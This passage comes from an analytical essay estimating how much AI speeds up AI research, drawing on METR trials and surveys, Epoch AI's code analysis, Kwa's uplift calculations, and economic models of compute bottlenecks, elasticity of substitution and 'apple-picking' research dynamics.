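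In other tasks, the quality of the model that writes the training text does seem to matter. In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on a passage, then had it answer questions about the passage without seeing it. After training on the passage alone, the model answered 33.5 percent of the questions correctly. When it also trained on its own notes about what followed from the passage, it scored 39.7 percent, and with notes by OpenAI's much more capable GPT-4.1 it scored 46.3 percent. Reinforcement learning then taught the small model to write more useful notes, and its score rose to 47.0 percent.

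Perhaps almost any competent model can reword a web page, but working out what follows from a text takes more ability. If so, the feedback through training material would get stronger as developers move from rewording existing text to writing hard problems and solutions. These experiments are too small and too different to settle whether this is true. They also measure how well small models learn, and the results may not carry over to a frontier model that already knows most of what is in the text.

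To measure how much a model's outputs contribute to its successor, we would ideally train the same successor three times with the same amount of compute: once on material from the current model, once on material from the previous model, and once on material made only by people. The difference in performance between the first and third would give the total contribution of the current model's outputs. The difference between the first and second would show how much improving the model that produces the material improves the successor, which is the part that counts towards feedback.

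We would learn a lot from even a small-scale version, repeated over several generations of models, because the public evidence has a gap here. Patel and Han's comparison of data and recipes excluded model-written text, and the usage figures from OpenAI and Anthropic measure how much work agents do, not how much a successor learns from what they write. We know least about practice tasks and model-written grades, although developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning.

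The companies could fill this gap but have reasons not to. According to CSET, the evidence on automated AI research comes almost entirely from patchy, voluntary company releases. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR examined Anthropic's internal data in the autumn of 2026 and concluded that AI was behind much of the company's faster pace. But according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to protect information that could speed up other developers. Companies have the same reason to withhold methods for using one model's outputs to build a better model.

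## How much faster AI makes researchers

*Researcher uplift* is the factor by which AI increases a researcher's or engineer's output. At an uplift of 2, a researcher with AI does in one week what would otherwise take two. The agent hours that OpenAI and Anthropic report don't measure uplift.

Uplift is hard to measure partly because people use the word for different things. With AI, a researcher might finish a typical task three times as fast and produce twice as much value in a month, while the laboratory's models improve only 1.5 times as fast because experiments must wait for chips. All three figures could be true at once, and people quote any of them as the speed-up from AI. The research effort in the feedback equation corresponds most closely to the second figure, the value produced.

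Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, also separates serial from parallel uplift. A serial uplift of 2 is as useful as having every researcher work twice as fast, and a parallel uplift of 2 is as useful as having twice as many researchers. Serial uplift is worth more because of crowding. At a λ of 0.5, doubling the number of researchers multiplies the pace of progress by only about 1.4.

### More tasks than value

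METR (2026) gives the example of a software engineer who writes documents and pull requests (sets of code changes submitted to a project). Before AI, each document or pull request takes an hour, and the engineer does four of each in an eight-hour day. AI halves the time for a pull request but doesn't help with documents. The engineer still spends half the day on each task, and now finishes four documents and eight pull requests.

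With AI, the old day's work would take six hours instead of eight, an uplift of 33 percent. But the new day's work would have taken twelve hours without AI instead of eight, an uplift of 50 percent. The gain in value is somewhere between the two. If value is the square root of the product of documents and pull requests, it rises by 41 percent.

The gap between the three measures of uplift widens as AI gets faster. If a pull request used to take five hours and now takes one, the uplift is 67 percent measured on the old work, 124 percent measured by value, and 200 percent measured on the new work.

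This happens because people do more of the tasks that AI speeds up. Economists face the same problem when they measure the cost of living, because shoppers switch to goods that have fallen in price. *Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) models a person who divides a limited amount of time among tasks to get the most value from it. That person's uplift in value is at least the uplift on old tasks and at most the uplift on new ones. Real people misjudge where AI helps them, and METR warns that this could even reverse the order.

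METR's researchers call a job that somebody does only because AI has made it quick a "Cadillac task". Suppose a chart would take 20 hours to program by hand but takes one hour with AI, and is as useful to the project as 90 minutes of ordinary work. AI makes the task 20 times faster, but the researcher gains only the equivalent of half an hour's work. Kwa has seen colleagues redo a project's entire statistical method for a single sanity check.

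### Randomised trials

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) describes METR's first trial, which ran between February and June 2025. Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks from software projects they had worked on for five years on average. A simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

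The tasks took 19 percent longer with AI (confidence interval 2 to 39 percent). The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, and after the study they still believed it had saved them 20 percent.

The developers described each task before the coin flip, so AI could not improve the result just by producing more code, as it could in earlier studies that counted lines of code or pull requests. But the setting was hard for AI because the projects averaged over a million lines of code and had strict standards, and the developers already knew the projects well. Researchers write a lot of new, short-lived code, so the slowdown may not have applied to them even in early 2025.

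METR (2026) started a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial needed 18 percent less time with AI than without it, with an interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. The new recruits needed 4 percent less, with an interval from 15 percent less to 9 percent more. These estimates correspond to speed-ups of about 1.2 and 1.04 times, but both intervals include no effect.

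METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger, because the study missed the people and tasks that AI helps most. More developers refused to take part, because they would have had to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30 and 50 percent of those who did take part said they had held back some tasks because they might have had to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. Developers who ran several agents at once also found it hard to say how long any one task had taken.

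A trial can miss most of AI's speed-up if developers leave out the tasks where AI helps most. Suppose a developer has 100 hours of work, and AI cuts the time needed by 4 percent for 70 of those hours and by 90 percent for the other 30. All the work would take about 70 hours with AI, a speed-up of 1.4. If the developer submits only the tasks where AI saves 4 percent, the trial measures a speed-up of 1.04.

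So the 2025 slowdown is out of date, but the second trial did not produce a reliable number to replace it.

### Surveys

Surveys can estimate AI's effect without requiring anyone to stop using it. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, more than a third of them academics and PhD students. It asked about value in three ways, including how many months respondents would have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's, and how many copies of themselves, all without AI, their team would need to replace them. The median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2. When METR asked about speed instead, the median was 3, as we would expect if people spend part of their time on Cadillac tasks.

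The median respondent also estimated the uplift in value at 1.3 for March 2025, when AI was slowing down the developers in METR's first trial. Those developers believed AI made them 1.25 times as fast, but they actually worked 0.84 times as fast, so they overestimated the factor by about half. If the 2026 respondents made the same error, the correct figure would be about 1.3 instead of their answer of 2. They may be better judges after another year of using these tools, but nobody has tested whether they are.

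There are other reasons to discount the answers. Only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed responded. METR's own employees, who knew about the 2025 result, reported less value than any other group. METR also looked closely at seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. It could see the public work of two of them, and is confident that both overstated the gain.

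Anthropic's employees report larger gains. The system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the technical report published with the model in April 2026, includes an internal survey in which the typical answer was about 4x (a geometric mean, according to the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*). METR describes the survey as a Slack poll of 130 people. METR suspects that people answering Anthropic's surveys estimate how long their current tasks would take without AI, which would overstate the gain in value. If so, the right comparison is with the median of 3x for speed in METR's own survey, which is fairly close to 4x.

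METR had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey about Claude Opus 4.6, which had fewer than 20 respondents. Anthropic cited the survey in a February 2026 report as evidence that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR replied that the survey provided little evidence either way. It objected to the small sample, the coarse answer options and the framing of the questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", which matters in such a small sample. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but based this on other evidence. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the report relied substantially on evidence that Anthropic had not made public, including the survey itself.

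The trend in such surveys could be more informative than any single answer, because a constant bias would partly cancel out. The AI Futures Project notes that Anthropic's figure rose from 1.25 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025 to 4 for Mythos Preview seven months later. But the 1.25 is a median among some of the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding agent, while the 4 is a different kind of average from a different group. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, estimates that AI currently speeds up coding by a factor of only about 2, based partly on Ryan Greenblatt's private estimate of 1.7 for AI research labour as a whole.

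### Days with more than 24 hours of work

Epoch AI examined the work of 41 core contributors to the public code of OpenAI's Codex instead of surveying them. Three AI models read each accepted pull request and estimated how long an experienced engineer would need to write the same code without AI. Epoch AI took the middle estimate for each pull request and added up each contributor's hours for each day.

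| Quarter | Days of work studied | At least 12 hours | At least 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| April–June 2025 | 101 | 14.9% | 2.0% |
| July–September 2025 | 422 | 7.1% | 0.7% |
| October–December 2025 | 578 | 7.3% | 1.0% |
| January–March 2026 | 913 | 18.0% | 5.1% |
| April–June 2026 | 844 | 25.1% | 8.2% |

(The first and last quarters are incomplete.)

The share of days on which researchers used AI to do work that would have taken them at least 24 hours unaided rose from 2 to 8 percent in a year. Nobody could do that much alone in a day, even without sleeping. The 2 percent comes from just two days, so the later quarters of 2025 are a better baseline. Compared with those quarters, most of the rise came in the first half of 2026.

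Epoch AI treats these estimates as an upper bound on the time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less, or something else, rather than spend 30 hours writing the same code by hand. In METR's terms, the study estimates the uplift on new tasks, which is the highest of the three measures. The estimates also varied between the models that judged the code, and for the median pull request the highest was 2.5 times the lowest. The share of exceptional days doesn't give an average uplift either, since 75% of the days in the latest quarter held less than 12 hours of work.

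### From eight times the code to an uplift above 2

Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. In a July 2026 note, Kwa works out what this implies for a researcher's total output. The conclusions are Kwa's own, and some colleagues at METR disagree with them.

Eight times the code is not eight times the research, because researchers also read, think, plan and talk to each other. Kwa combines the two kinds of work with a Cobb-Douglas function, a standard formula in economics for output that needs more than one input. If s is the share of time that researchers spent on coding before AI, then:

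researcher uplift = (growth in code)^s × (growth in other work)^(1 − s)

Kwa sets s at 0.5 and assumes that AI helps only with code, so the amount of other work stays the same. The uplift is then the square root of 8, or 2.83.

The value of s comes from asking people what seemed reasonable, and it greatly affects the uplift, which would be 1.9 if s were 0.3 and 4.3 if s were 0.7. Researchers who used to spend a third of their time coding would have an uplift of exactly 2, so the claim that uplift exceeds 2 is true only if they spent more than a third.

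The result depends much less on how well code can substitute for other work. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). When σ is low, extra code helps little without more of the other work, and when σ is high, code can easily replace that work. The table shows what an eightfold rise in code would imply at different values of σ.

| σ | Coding speed-up per hour | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
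|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

The estimated uplift is about the same whether σ is low or high. At a low σ, extra code is not much use without more of the other work, so researchers spend less of their time coding. They could then produce eight times the code only if AI made each hour of coding enormously faster, which would free a lot of time for everything else. At a high σ, they spend nearly all their time coding, so a fourfold speed-up per hour is enough. The similarity is partly luck, because the estimate is least sensitive to σ when code has grown about 7.4-fold. If Anthropic measured how much time its researchers now spend coding, it could also narrow down σ.

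The model treats all code alike, but AI probably speeds up throwaway scripts more than code that an expensive training run depends on. Kwa therefore also tries a version that separates low-stakes from high-stakes code. If the two kinds took equal amounts of coding time before AI, the eightfold rise could come from a 23-fold speed-up on low-stakes code and a 2.8-fold speed-up on high-stakes code, and the uplift would be 2.5. The uplift ranges from 2.3 to 2.7 across the mixes that Kwa finds plausible.

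These estimates assume that a line of code is worth as much as it was before AI, but it may be worth less. In METR's first trial, developers wrote more lines for a task when they could use AI, with a rough central estimate of 1.83 times as many. Dividing the eightfold rise by 1.83 leaves 4.4 times the code, and the version with two kinds of code then gives an uplift of 1.8 to 2.1. Some of the new code also goes into Cadillac tasks. Researchers may also be coding more because it has become fun, in which case we can no longer infer what is valuable from how they spend their time.

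Nate Rush, who worked on the 2025 trial, thinks these discounts could defeat the argument. If AI code is 1.5 times as long and about half of it has very little value, the real increase is closer to 2.5-fold. Kwa's basic formula then gives an uplift of only 1.6.

However, if AI also makes the rest of a researcher's work 1.3 times as productive, the basic estimate rises from 2.8 to 3.2. Overall, Kwa thinks coding agents alone probably give Anthropic's researchers an uplift above 2, with 2.5 as a reasonable central figure. I find an uplift somewhat above 1.5 easier to defend than one above 2, because the discounts for length and low value multiply and nobody outside Anthropic can measure either.

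### Why doubling overall progress takes an uplift of about 3.5

In the Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic also stated that AI was "well short of" doubling the overall pace of its progress. Kwa sees no conflict between this and an uplift above 2, because overall progress also depends on computation, which faster researchers don't automatically get more of. Kwa uses a formula from Greenblatt:

overall speed-up = (researcher uplift)^0.55 × (growth in compute)^0.45

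To isolate the effect of AI on researchers, we hold compute fixed, so the last factor is 1. An uplift of 2.83 then makes progress 1.77 times as fast. Doubling the pace requires an uplift of 2^(1/0.55), or about 3.5.

The exponent of 0.55 is Greenblatt's judgement, and the uplift needed to double the pace is sensitive to it. That uplift would be 2.7 with an exponent of 0.7 and 5.7 with an exponent of 0.4.

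The formula can also be used to check Anthropic's survey. If researchers really had an uplift of 4, overall progress would be 2.1 times as fast, but the same document describes the speedup as "well short of" a doubling. Either the employees overestimated the value they were getting from AI, or labour matters less for progress than Greenblatt thinks.

Anthropic's statement describes the spring of 2026. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR judges it plausible that the company's mid-July models had already crossed its early warning threshold. METR also estimates that Anthropic's pace of progress has recently doubled, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives a range of 1.3 to 3 times for that estimate. The estimate covers the speed of the whole programme from all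 causes, so it isn't another estimate of researcher uplift.

### Comparing two models

Feedback strength depends on how much more uplift the next model gives researchers than the current one, so a trial that compares AI with no AI can't measure it. If North's current and next models both give its researchers an uplift of 3, such trials would show a large effect, but the elasticity ρ, which links research effort to capability, would be zero.

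If the next model raises the uplift from 3 to 4.5, research effort grows 1.5-fold with the same staff. We could then calculate ρ by dividing the logarithm of 1.5 by the logarithm of the gain in capability.

A study of feedback should therefore give some researchers the current model and others its predecessor, and keep everything else the same. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot of this kind from November. METR randomly gave participants either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. They all had eight working hours to speed up the same script for fine-tuning a model (training it further on new examples). Participants with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8.

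This design avoids the problems that spoiled METR's second trial. Nobody has to work without AI, so keen AI users have less reason to decline to take part. There is only one task, so people can't switch to tasks that suit AI better.

But the 1.8 comes from a single task, so it may not apply to research in general. The task was to make a program faster, and AI is often unusually good at work that a computer can score. If Fable 5 made half of a researcher's work 1.8 times as fast and didn't speed up the other half, the overall speed-up would be about 1.3. METR's survey covers all of a person's work and allows a similar comparison over time, though this relies on respondents' memories. They estimated that AI multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 a year later, which would make them about 1.5 times as productive as they were with the previous year's models.

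To estimate ρ from the pilot, METR would also need a measure of how much more capable Fable 5 is than Opus 4.6. It would then have to repeat the experiment with later pairs of models, on a wider range of research tasks, because a large gain between two models could be a one-off. Each pair would need a new task, or a starting program with enough room for improvement.

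## Whether compute, data or human judgement holds research back

Greenblatt's formula for overall progress assumes that a developer can always make up for scarce chips with enough extra labour. If that assumption is wrong, progress could be only a few times faster even if AI multiplied research labour a thousandfold.

### Ten times the labour on the same chips

Economists call two inputs *substitutes* if a firm can easily replace one with the other, and *complements* if more of one is little use without more of the other. One formula covers both cases. With equal weights on labour and experimental compute:

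research output = (½ × labour^r + ½ × compute^r)^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution, which Kwa used earlier for code and other work. Labour and compute are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. When σ is 1, research output is the square root of their product. In the table, compute stays at its starting level and only labour increases.

| σ | Output with 10 times the labour | 100 times | 1,000 times | Highest possible |
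|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 10.4 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 | No limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | 266 | No limit |

When σ is 0.5, no amount of labour can more than double research output. The formula treats both inputs alike, so unlimited chips with no extra labour couldn't more than double it either. The rows are fairly close together at ten times the labour and very far apart at a thousand times, which makes σ hard to estimate from the modest changes of the past.

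Substitution also affects the strength of the feedback. Suppose AI does all the research, and doubling algorithmic efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers. Once labour has grown tenfold, a further 1 percent increase in labour raises research output by 0.09 percent if σ is 0.5, 0.5 percent if σ is 1, and 0.76 percent if σ is 2. The return to research would then have to exceed 11, 2 or 1.3 respectively for acceleration to sustain itself. If σ is 0.5, the required return rises without limit as labour grows further.

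*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) derives the long-run version of this result. If σ is below 1 and compute is fixed, algorithms can improve explosively only if ideas get easier to find as efficiency rises (β < 0). Whitfill and Wu consider a negative β fairly implausible, because a constant number of human researchers could then have set off an explosion without AI.

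### What four companies bought as computation got cheaper

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu collected yearly figures for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, covering various years between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over that period. If a company responds to such a change by buying much more compute per employee, the two must be easy to substitute for each other. The 27 observations give a σ of 2.58, which suggests that labour and compute are strong substitutes.

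But researchers may need experiments close in size to the newest models. A second version of the analysis therefore counts how many experiments of that size a company could run. Each one became more expensive as the models grew, even though a unit of computation became cheaper. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on compute, as we would expect if they could not do without such experiments. This version gives a σ of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

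The second estimate has a serious weakness because companies do not publish how much compute they use for research. Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments the same every year. Once the equation also controls for training compute, only the number of employees can respond to prices. Whitfill and Wu warn that this estimate in particular could be badly wrong. The first estimate uses better data, but if it were correct, controlling for training compute should not have changed its result.

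OpenAI's spending shows how uncertain the one-third figure is. By Epoch AI's estimate, the company labelled about $3 billion of its 2024 spending as training and $2 billion as research, but only a tenth of the total went into final training runs. Epoch AI attributes the rest to scaling experiments, synthetic data, basic research and similar work, and has found the same pattern at other companies. On these figures, OpenAI used nine times as much compute outside its final runs as in them, which is 27 times what Whitfill and Wu's ratio implies. A constant error of that size would not affect their estimates, because their method uses only changes. If the ratio changed over the decade, both estimates could be wrong.

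Spending can also give a rough idea of how much each input matters now. Cunningham and colleagues show that if a company chooses its inputs to minimise costs, an input's share of spending equals its elasticity. They cite a 2024 estimate that researchers' pay was about a third of the cost of developing a model. On that basis, 1 percent more labour adds a third of a percent to research output. If the share stayed at a third, ten times the labour would give 2.2 times the output, and the return to research would have to exceed 3 for acceleration to sustain itself.

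AI labour also runs on chips that could otherwise run experiments. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI as saying in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used by internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

### Five researchers imagine 900 times the labour

In March 2024, interviewers asked five current or former researchers at leading AI companies to imagine that their employer replaced every person with 30 digital copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. The company would have 900 times as much labour, enough chips to run the copies, and the usual growth in compute for everything else. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports that the researchers expected progress to be 2 to 20 times faster, though they were very unsure.

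Most of them thought the time needed to run experiments would be the main constraint. One said that researchers already had a backlog of experiments waiting for compute. They disagreed about how much better the experiments could get. One thought people were already good at choosing experiments, and that noisy results limit how well anyone can choose them. Another thought a few experiments produce most of the value, so better choices could help a lot.

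If we treat the pace of progress as research output and use the equal-weights formula, a range of 2 to 20 implies a σ between 0.5 and about 0.93, which makes labour and compute complements. But this leaves out crowding. With a crowding exponent λ of 0.5, research output must rise 400-fold for progress to become 20 times faster, and that would require a σ well above 1. So even if the researchers were right about the pace, their answers would be consistent with either side of the dispute.

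The interviewers found the five interviewees through their own contacts, and say this group best represents people who expect fairly fast progress. The interviews also took place before reasoning models came out.

### Getting more out of the same chips

Estimates of σ from the rest of the economy suggest a severe limit. One estimate of σ between labour and capital in American manufacturing is 0.7. If σ were the same between research labour and compute, and the two had equal weights, AI progress could never become more than about six times faster on a fixed stock of chips. Tom Davidson disputes this comparison in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025).

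Part of the objection is that such estimates typically come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital changes about twofold, while a software-driven takeoff would change it by many orders of magnitude. The estimates also tend to be higher over longer periods, perhaps because firms need time to reorganise around an input that has become plentiful. That might take a factory years, but Davidson thinks fast-thinking AI researchers might do it in weeks.

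The other part concerns how researchers use their chips. They could test ideas on smaller models, stop failing experiments early, and design more informative experiments. More efficient algorithms would also let them train more models of a given capability on the same chips, so the number of experiments would grow even if compute did not. AIs that do research could become more intelligent as well as more numerous, and the manufacturing estimates do not cover the gain in intelligence. In a survey that Davidson cites, eight AI researchers gave a median guess that progress would be six times faster if every colleague were as good as the company's best.

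Several of these savings have limits. In Forethought's interviews, researchers said teams already remove most bugs at small scale before a large run, and companies already use their chips efficiently for large experiments. They expected larger gains for small experiments, where writing the code accounts for most of the cost. Those gains help only if the results carry over to large models. One researcher gave the example of training on human feedback, which works for GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not have improved GPT-2.

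Davidson replies that researchers cannot depend on near-frontier experiments as much as sceptics believe. Over the past decade, training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so there were enough chips for fewer and fewer experiments near the size of the largest models, yet algorithmic progress didn't slow down. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, answers that the experiments that leading companies call small have grown too. A test on a few hundred of the best chips is tiny compared with a frontier run, but may be large enough to show which ideas work at scale.

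Davidson's best guess is that σ lies between about 0.83 and 1. In that range, compute hardly slows the early part of a takeoff but could stop it after a few orders of magnitude of progress. Davidson puts the chance of a hundred-thousandfold rise in effective compute within a year, on fixed hardware, at 10 to 40 percent. The argument that compute limits AI research less strictly than inputs limit manufacturing is persuasive, but the figure of 0.83 comes mostly from Davidson's judgement that lower ceilings on progress are implausible.

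### Methods that pay off only in large training runs

Algorithmic progress could also stall for lack of *training* compute, even if researchers could run every experiment they wanted. Gundlach and colleagues traced most of the efficiency gains up to 2023 to two changes that save more compute in larger runs. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* uses their projections to compare efficiency gains with and without growth in training runs. With the actual growth, efficiency rose 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025. Had training runs stayed at 10^18 operations, it would have risen 155-fold, and nearly all of that would have come from the switch to transformers.

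This weakens Davidson's point about near-frontier experiments. Measured progress may have stayed steady partly because training runs kept growing and made existing methods more valuable.

Cunningham and colleagues illustrate an extreme case with a short formula, in which A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute:

capability = (the smaller of A and T) × T

Suppose training compute, T, is 100. Raising A from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000. Raising A further to 1,000 adds nothing, because T is now the smaller number. If the developer then doubles T to 200, capability quadruples to 40,000. An AI could therefore find much better algorithms and get little benefit from them until somebody built more data centres.

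A team with few chips could also miss methods that help mainly at large scale. Josephson's example is multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a transformer needs. When it appeared in 2019, researchers tested it mainly on small models, where memory was not a problem, so it seemed to offer little until models grew. Josephson's team found that three improvements that work at any scale together cut the compute a small model needed by a factor of 3.5, compared with a factor of 10 to 50 for the transformer at large scale.

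Cunningham and colleagues also give the counterargument. Researchers may have found methods that suit large runs because they knew larger runs were coming, and they had little reason to look for methods that get more out of a fixed number of chips. If compute stopped growing, or if an AI had to improve itself on fixed hardware, the search would shift towards those methods. Economists call this *directed technical change*.

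The NanoGPT speedrun offers a partial test, because its contributors work at a small, fixed scale. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) reports that they made training 32 times faster in about two years, which is faster than most estimates of algorithmic progress at the frontier. Muon, a training procedure invented for the contest, later worked in Kimi K2, a model with a trillion weights. So researchers can find many savings at small scale, and some also work at large scale. But the contest began with code that left plenty of room for improvement, and contributors imported many of their ideas from elsewhere, including from projects with far more compute.

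Scale dependence could even make a later takeoff faster. According to Forethought's notes, larger training runs make new ideas available. Research at today's scale may run out of ideas, but an automated laboratory that started with 100,000 times as much training compute might find many improvements that nobody can detect now. It is also unclear how far reinforcement learning, the source of much recent progress, depends on scale. Epoch AI considers the net effect of scale dependence on a software-driven takeoff unclear, partly because earlier analyses that ignored it also used low estimates of software progress.

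### Experiments that could settle the dispute

The effects of labour and compute are hard to separate in historical data because companies increased both at once. A developer could separate them by giving research teams randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing their progress. If it also varied the number of researchers, it could directly estimate σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute. For example, if doubling either input alone raised output by a third and doubling both doubled it, σ would be 0.5, with equal weights on the two inputs.

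Cunningham and colleagues note that such a trial would be expensive and suggest replacing some of the people with AI agents. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. The managers would be guessing, but they make this trade-off as part of their job.

Researchers could test whether small models are a reliable guide to larger ones by taking many improvements that look good on small models, trying them at several larger sizes, and recording how often their ranking changes. If it rarely changes, AI researchers could do most of their work on small models. The last step would still require runs near the frontier, which only a few companies can afford.

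### Data that nobody can generate by thinking

A large AI workforce could produce much of its own training data. One of the researchers Forethought interviewed suggested organising copies of a model into something like a bureaucracy, having them work on hard problems, and training the next model to imitate what they produce together. Cunningham and colleagues also think AI could help supply post-training data. They expect less from better filtering of web text, which looks like a one-time gain.

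This works best where the computer can provide the feedback. Another interviewee pointed out that robotics depends on data from the physical world, and that AI for protein folding or fusion reactors needs real measurements to confirm that it works. Getting those measurements would be extremely slow compared with the thinking of 900 times as many researchers. The interviewee thought those researchers might be best used to design laboratories that deliver physical results faster.

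The need for data from the physical world therefore does little to slow the loop in which each model improves its successor, since an AI can learn to write and test training code entirely within a data centre. It does much more to limit how soon the resulting models become good at everything else.

### The tasks left to people

Human judgement can hold research back just as scarce chips can. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, finds that the effect of AI on a research field depends on the share of tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how strongly the remaining tasks limit overall progress. In the earlier example of a 100-hour project, the 20 hours spent deciding what to try limited the speed-up to five times, however fast AI did the rest.

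Running more copies of the same AI doesn't reduce that 20 percent, but a more capable AI might take over some of it. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) builds a model around this difference, in which better technology lets developers get more AI research from each unit of compute and also shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do.

In the simplest case, where people are the only limit, halving their share from 20 to 10 percent raises the maximum speed-up from 5 to 10. With a return to research of 1, acceleration would sustain itself only if the human share more than halved each time algorithmic efficiency doubled. A laboratory could therefore automate 95 percent of its research and still slow down, if the last 5 percent proved stubborn. (The paper's model leaves out shortages of compute for training and experiments, so it covers only one of the possible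 limits.)

The tasks left to people will probably require what researchers call taste, such as choosing a problem or noticing that a promising result is misleading. The evidence on whether AI lacks taste is mixed. Cunningham and colleagues cite one study in which experts rated AI's research ideas highly compared with people's, and another that found AI weak at both taste and carrying out the work.

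### The apple-picking model

Most models of AI-assisted research assume that AI makes researchers more productive or adds to their number, so progress speeds up and stays faster. Cunningham and Shetty instead treat research that agents do on their own as apple picking, in which agents quickly pick all the low apples and only people can reach the high ones.

Let h be the fraction of apples within the agent's reach, P the money spent on people and G the money spent on agents. If p and a are the rates at which people and agents find apples, then:

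fraction of apples left = h × e^(−pP − aG) + (1 − h) × e^(−pP)

The first term is the low apples, which both can pick, and the second is the high ones. Suppose the agent can reach 60 percent of the apples and finds them five times as fast per dollar. With p at 1 and a at 5 per million dollars, the result is:

| Spending | Apples left by agents alone | Apples left by people alone |
|---|---|---|
| $200,000 | 62% | 82% |
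| $360,000 | 50% | 70% |
| $900,000 | 41% | 41% |
| $2 million | 40% | 14% |

The agents are far ahead at first, but people catch up at about $900,000, and spending more than that on agents achieves almost nothing. The best plan is to spend the first $360,000 on agents and the rest on people, because at $360,000 another dollar buys the same progress from either.

Once people take over again, each extra dollar spent on their work removes the same proportion of the remaining apples as it would have without agents. Progress has jumped ahead, but it continues at its old pace until the next, taller agent causes another jump. If new agents are released often, the jumps could look like smooth growth.

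The evidence from early 2026 fits this pattern. AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent work on the training of a small language model for about two days. It tried some 700 changes and found about 20 that helped, mostly adjustments to settings. Together, these cut the time to reach GPT-2's level by 11 percent. In the NanoGPT contest, AI systems contributed improvements of around 1 percent by using faster library functions and merging operations on the chip. Muon, which people developed, had cut the time by 21 percent. Cunningham and Shetty think agents will find the main training run especially hard to improve, because testing whether a change works at full scale is slow and expensive.

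One essay estimates that in March 2026 AI agents could advance a well-optimised algorithm by about as much as a week of professional work would. Elsewhere it says a month, so the estimate is very loose. Stronger models have come out since.

The model also leaves out some ways in which agents could do better. A human discovery, such as a new network design, gives agents new easy improvements to find, and agents help people find the harder ones. There may also be many easy improvements left already.

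Acceleration can sustain itself even when each agent has diminishing returns. The jumps between generations get larger if each model finds enough new improvements to improve its successor by more than it was itself improved. Measured by METR's time horizon, a model with twice its predecessor's horizon would have to find enough new improvements to more than double the horizon of the next model. Whether this happens depends on how many improvements are slightly too difficult for the previous generation to find, which nobody knows.

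### Fast progress where results are easy to check

Agents can search well when a computer can score each attempt quickly and with little compute. Attempts to speed up chip code or improve prompts can be scored this way, but a new network design may need a large training run before anyone knows whether it is good. Cunningham and colleagues note that recent models beat people who had 8 to 40 hours to solve optimisation problems, but did poorly on complex debugging.

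If AI improves only the parts of training that are easy to check, progress speeds up, then slows once the other parts dominate the cost. If the parts AI can improve account for 80 percent of the cost of training a model, the total can fall at most fivefold. When efficiency triples every year, developers gain that much in about a year and a half anyway. AI could deliver the same gain in a few months, which would give observers good reason to think a takeoff had begun.

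The acceleration could also last but stay narrow, because the loop needs only the skills that help find better algorithms. Suppose the efficiency of North's algorithms doubles once this year and twice next year, and each doubling adds 4 points to its models' broader skills this year but only 1.5 next year. The algorithms would improve faster next year, while the models' progress in broader skills would slow from 4 points a year to 3. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one, with rapid advances in software, mathematics and games but slow progress in messier work.

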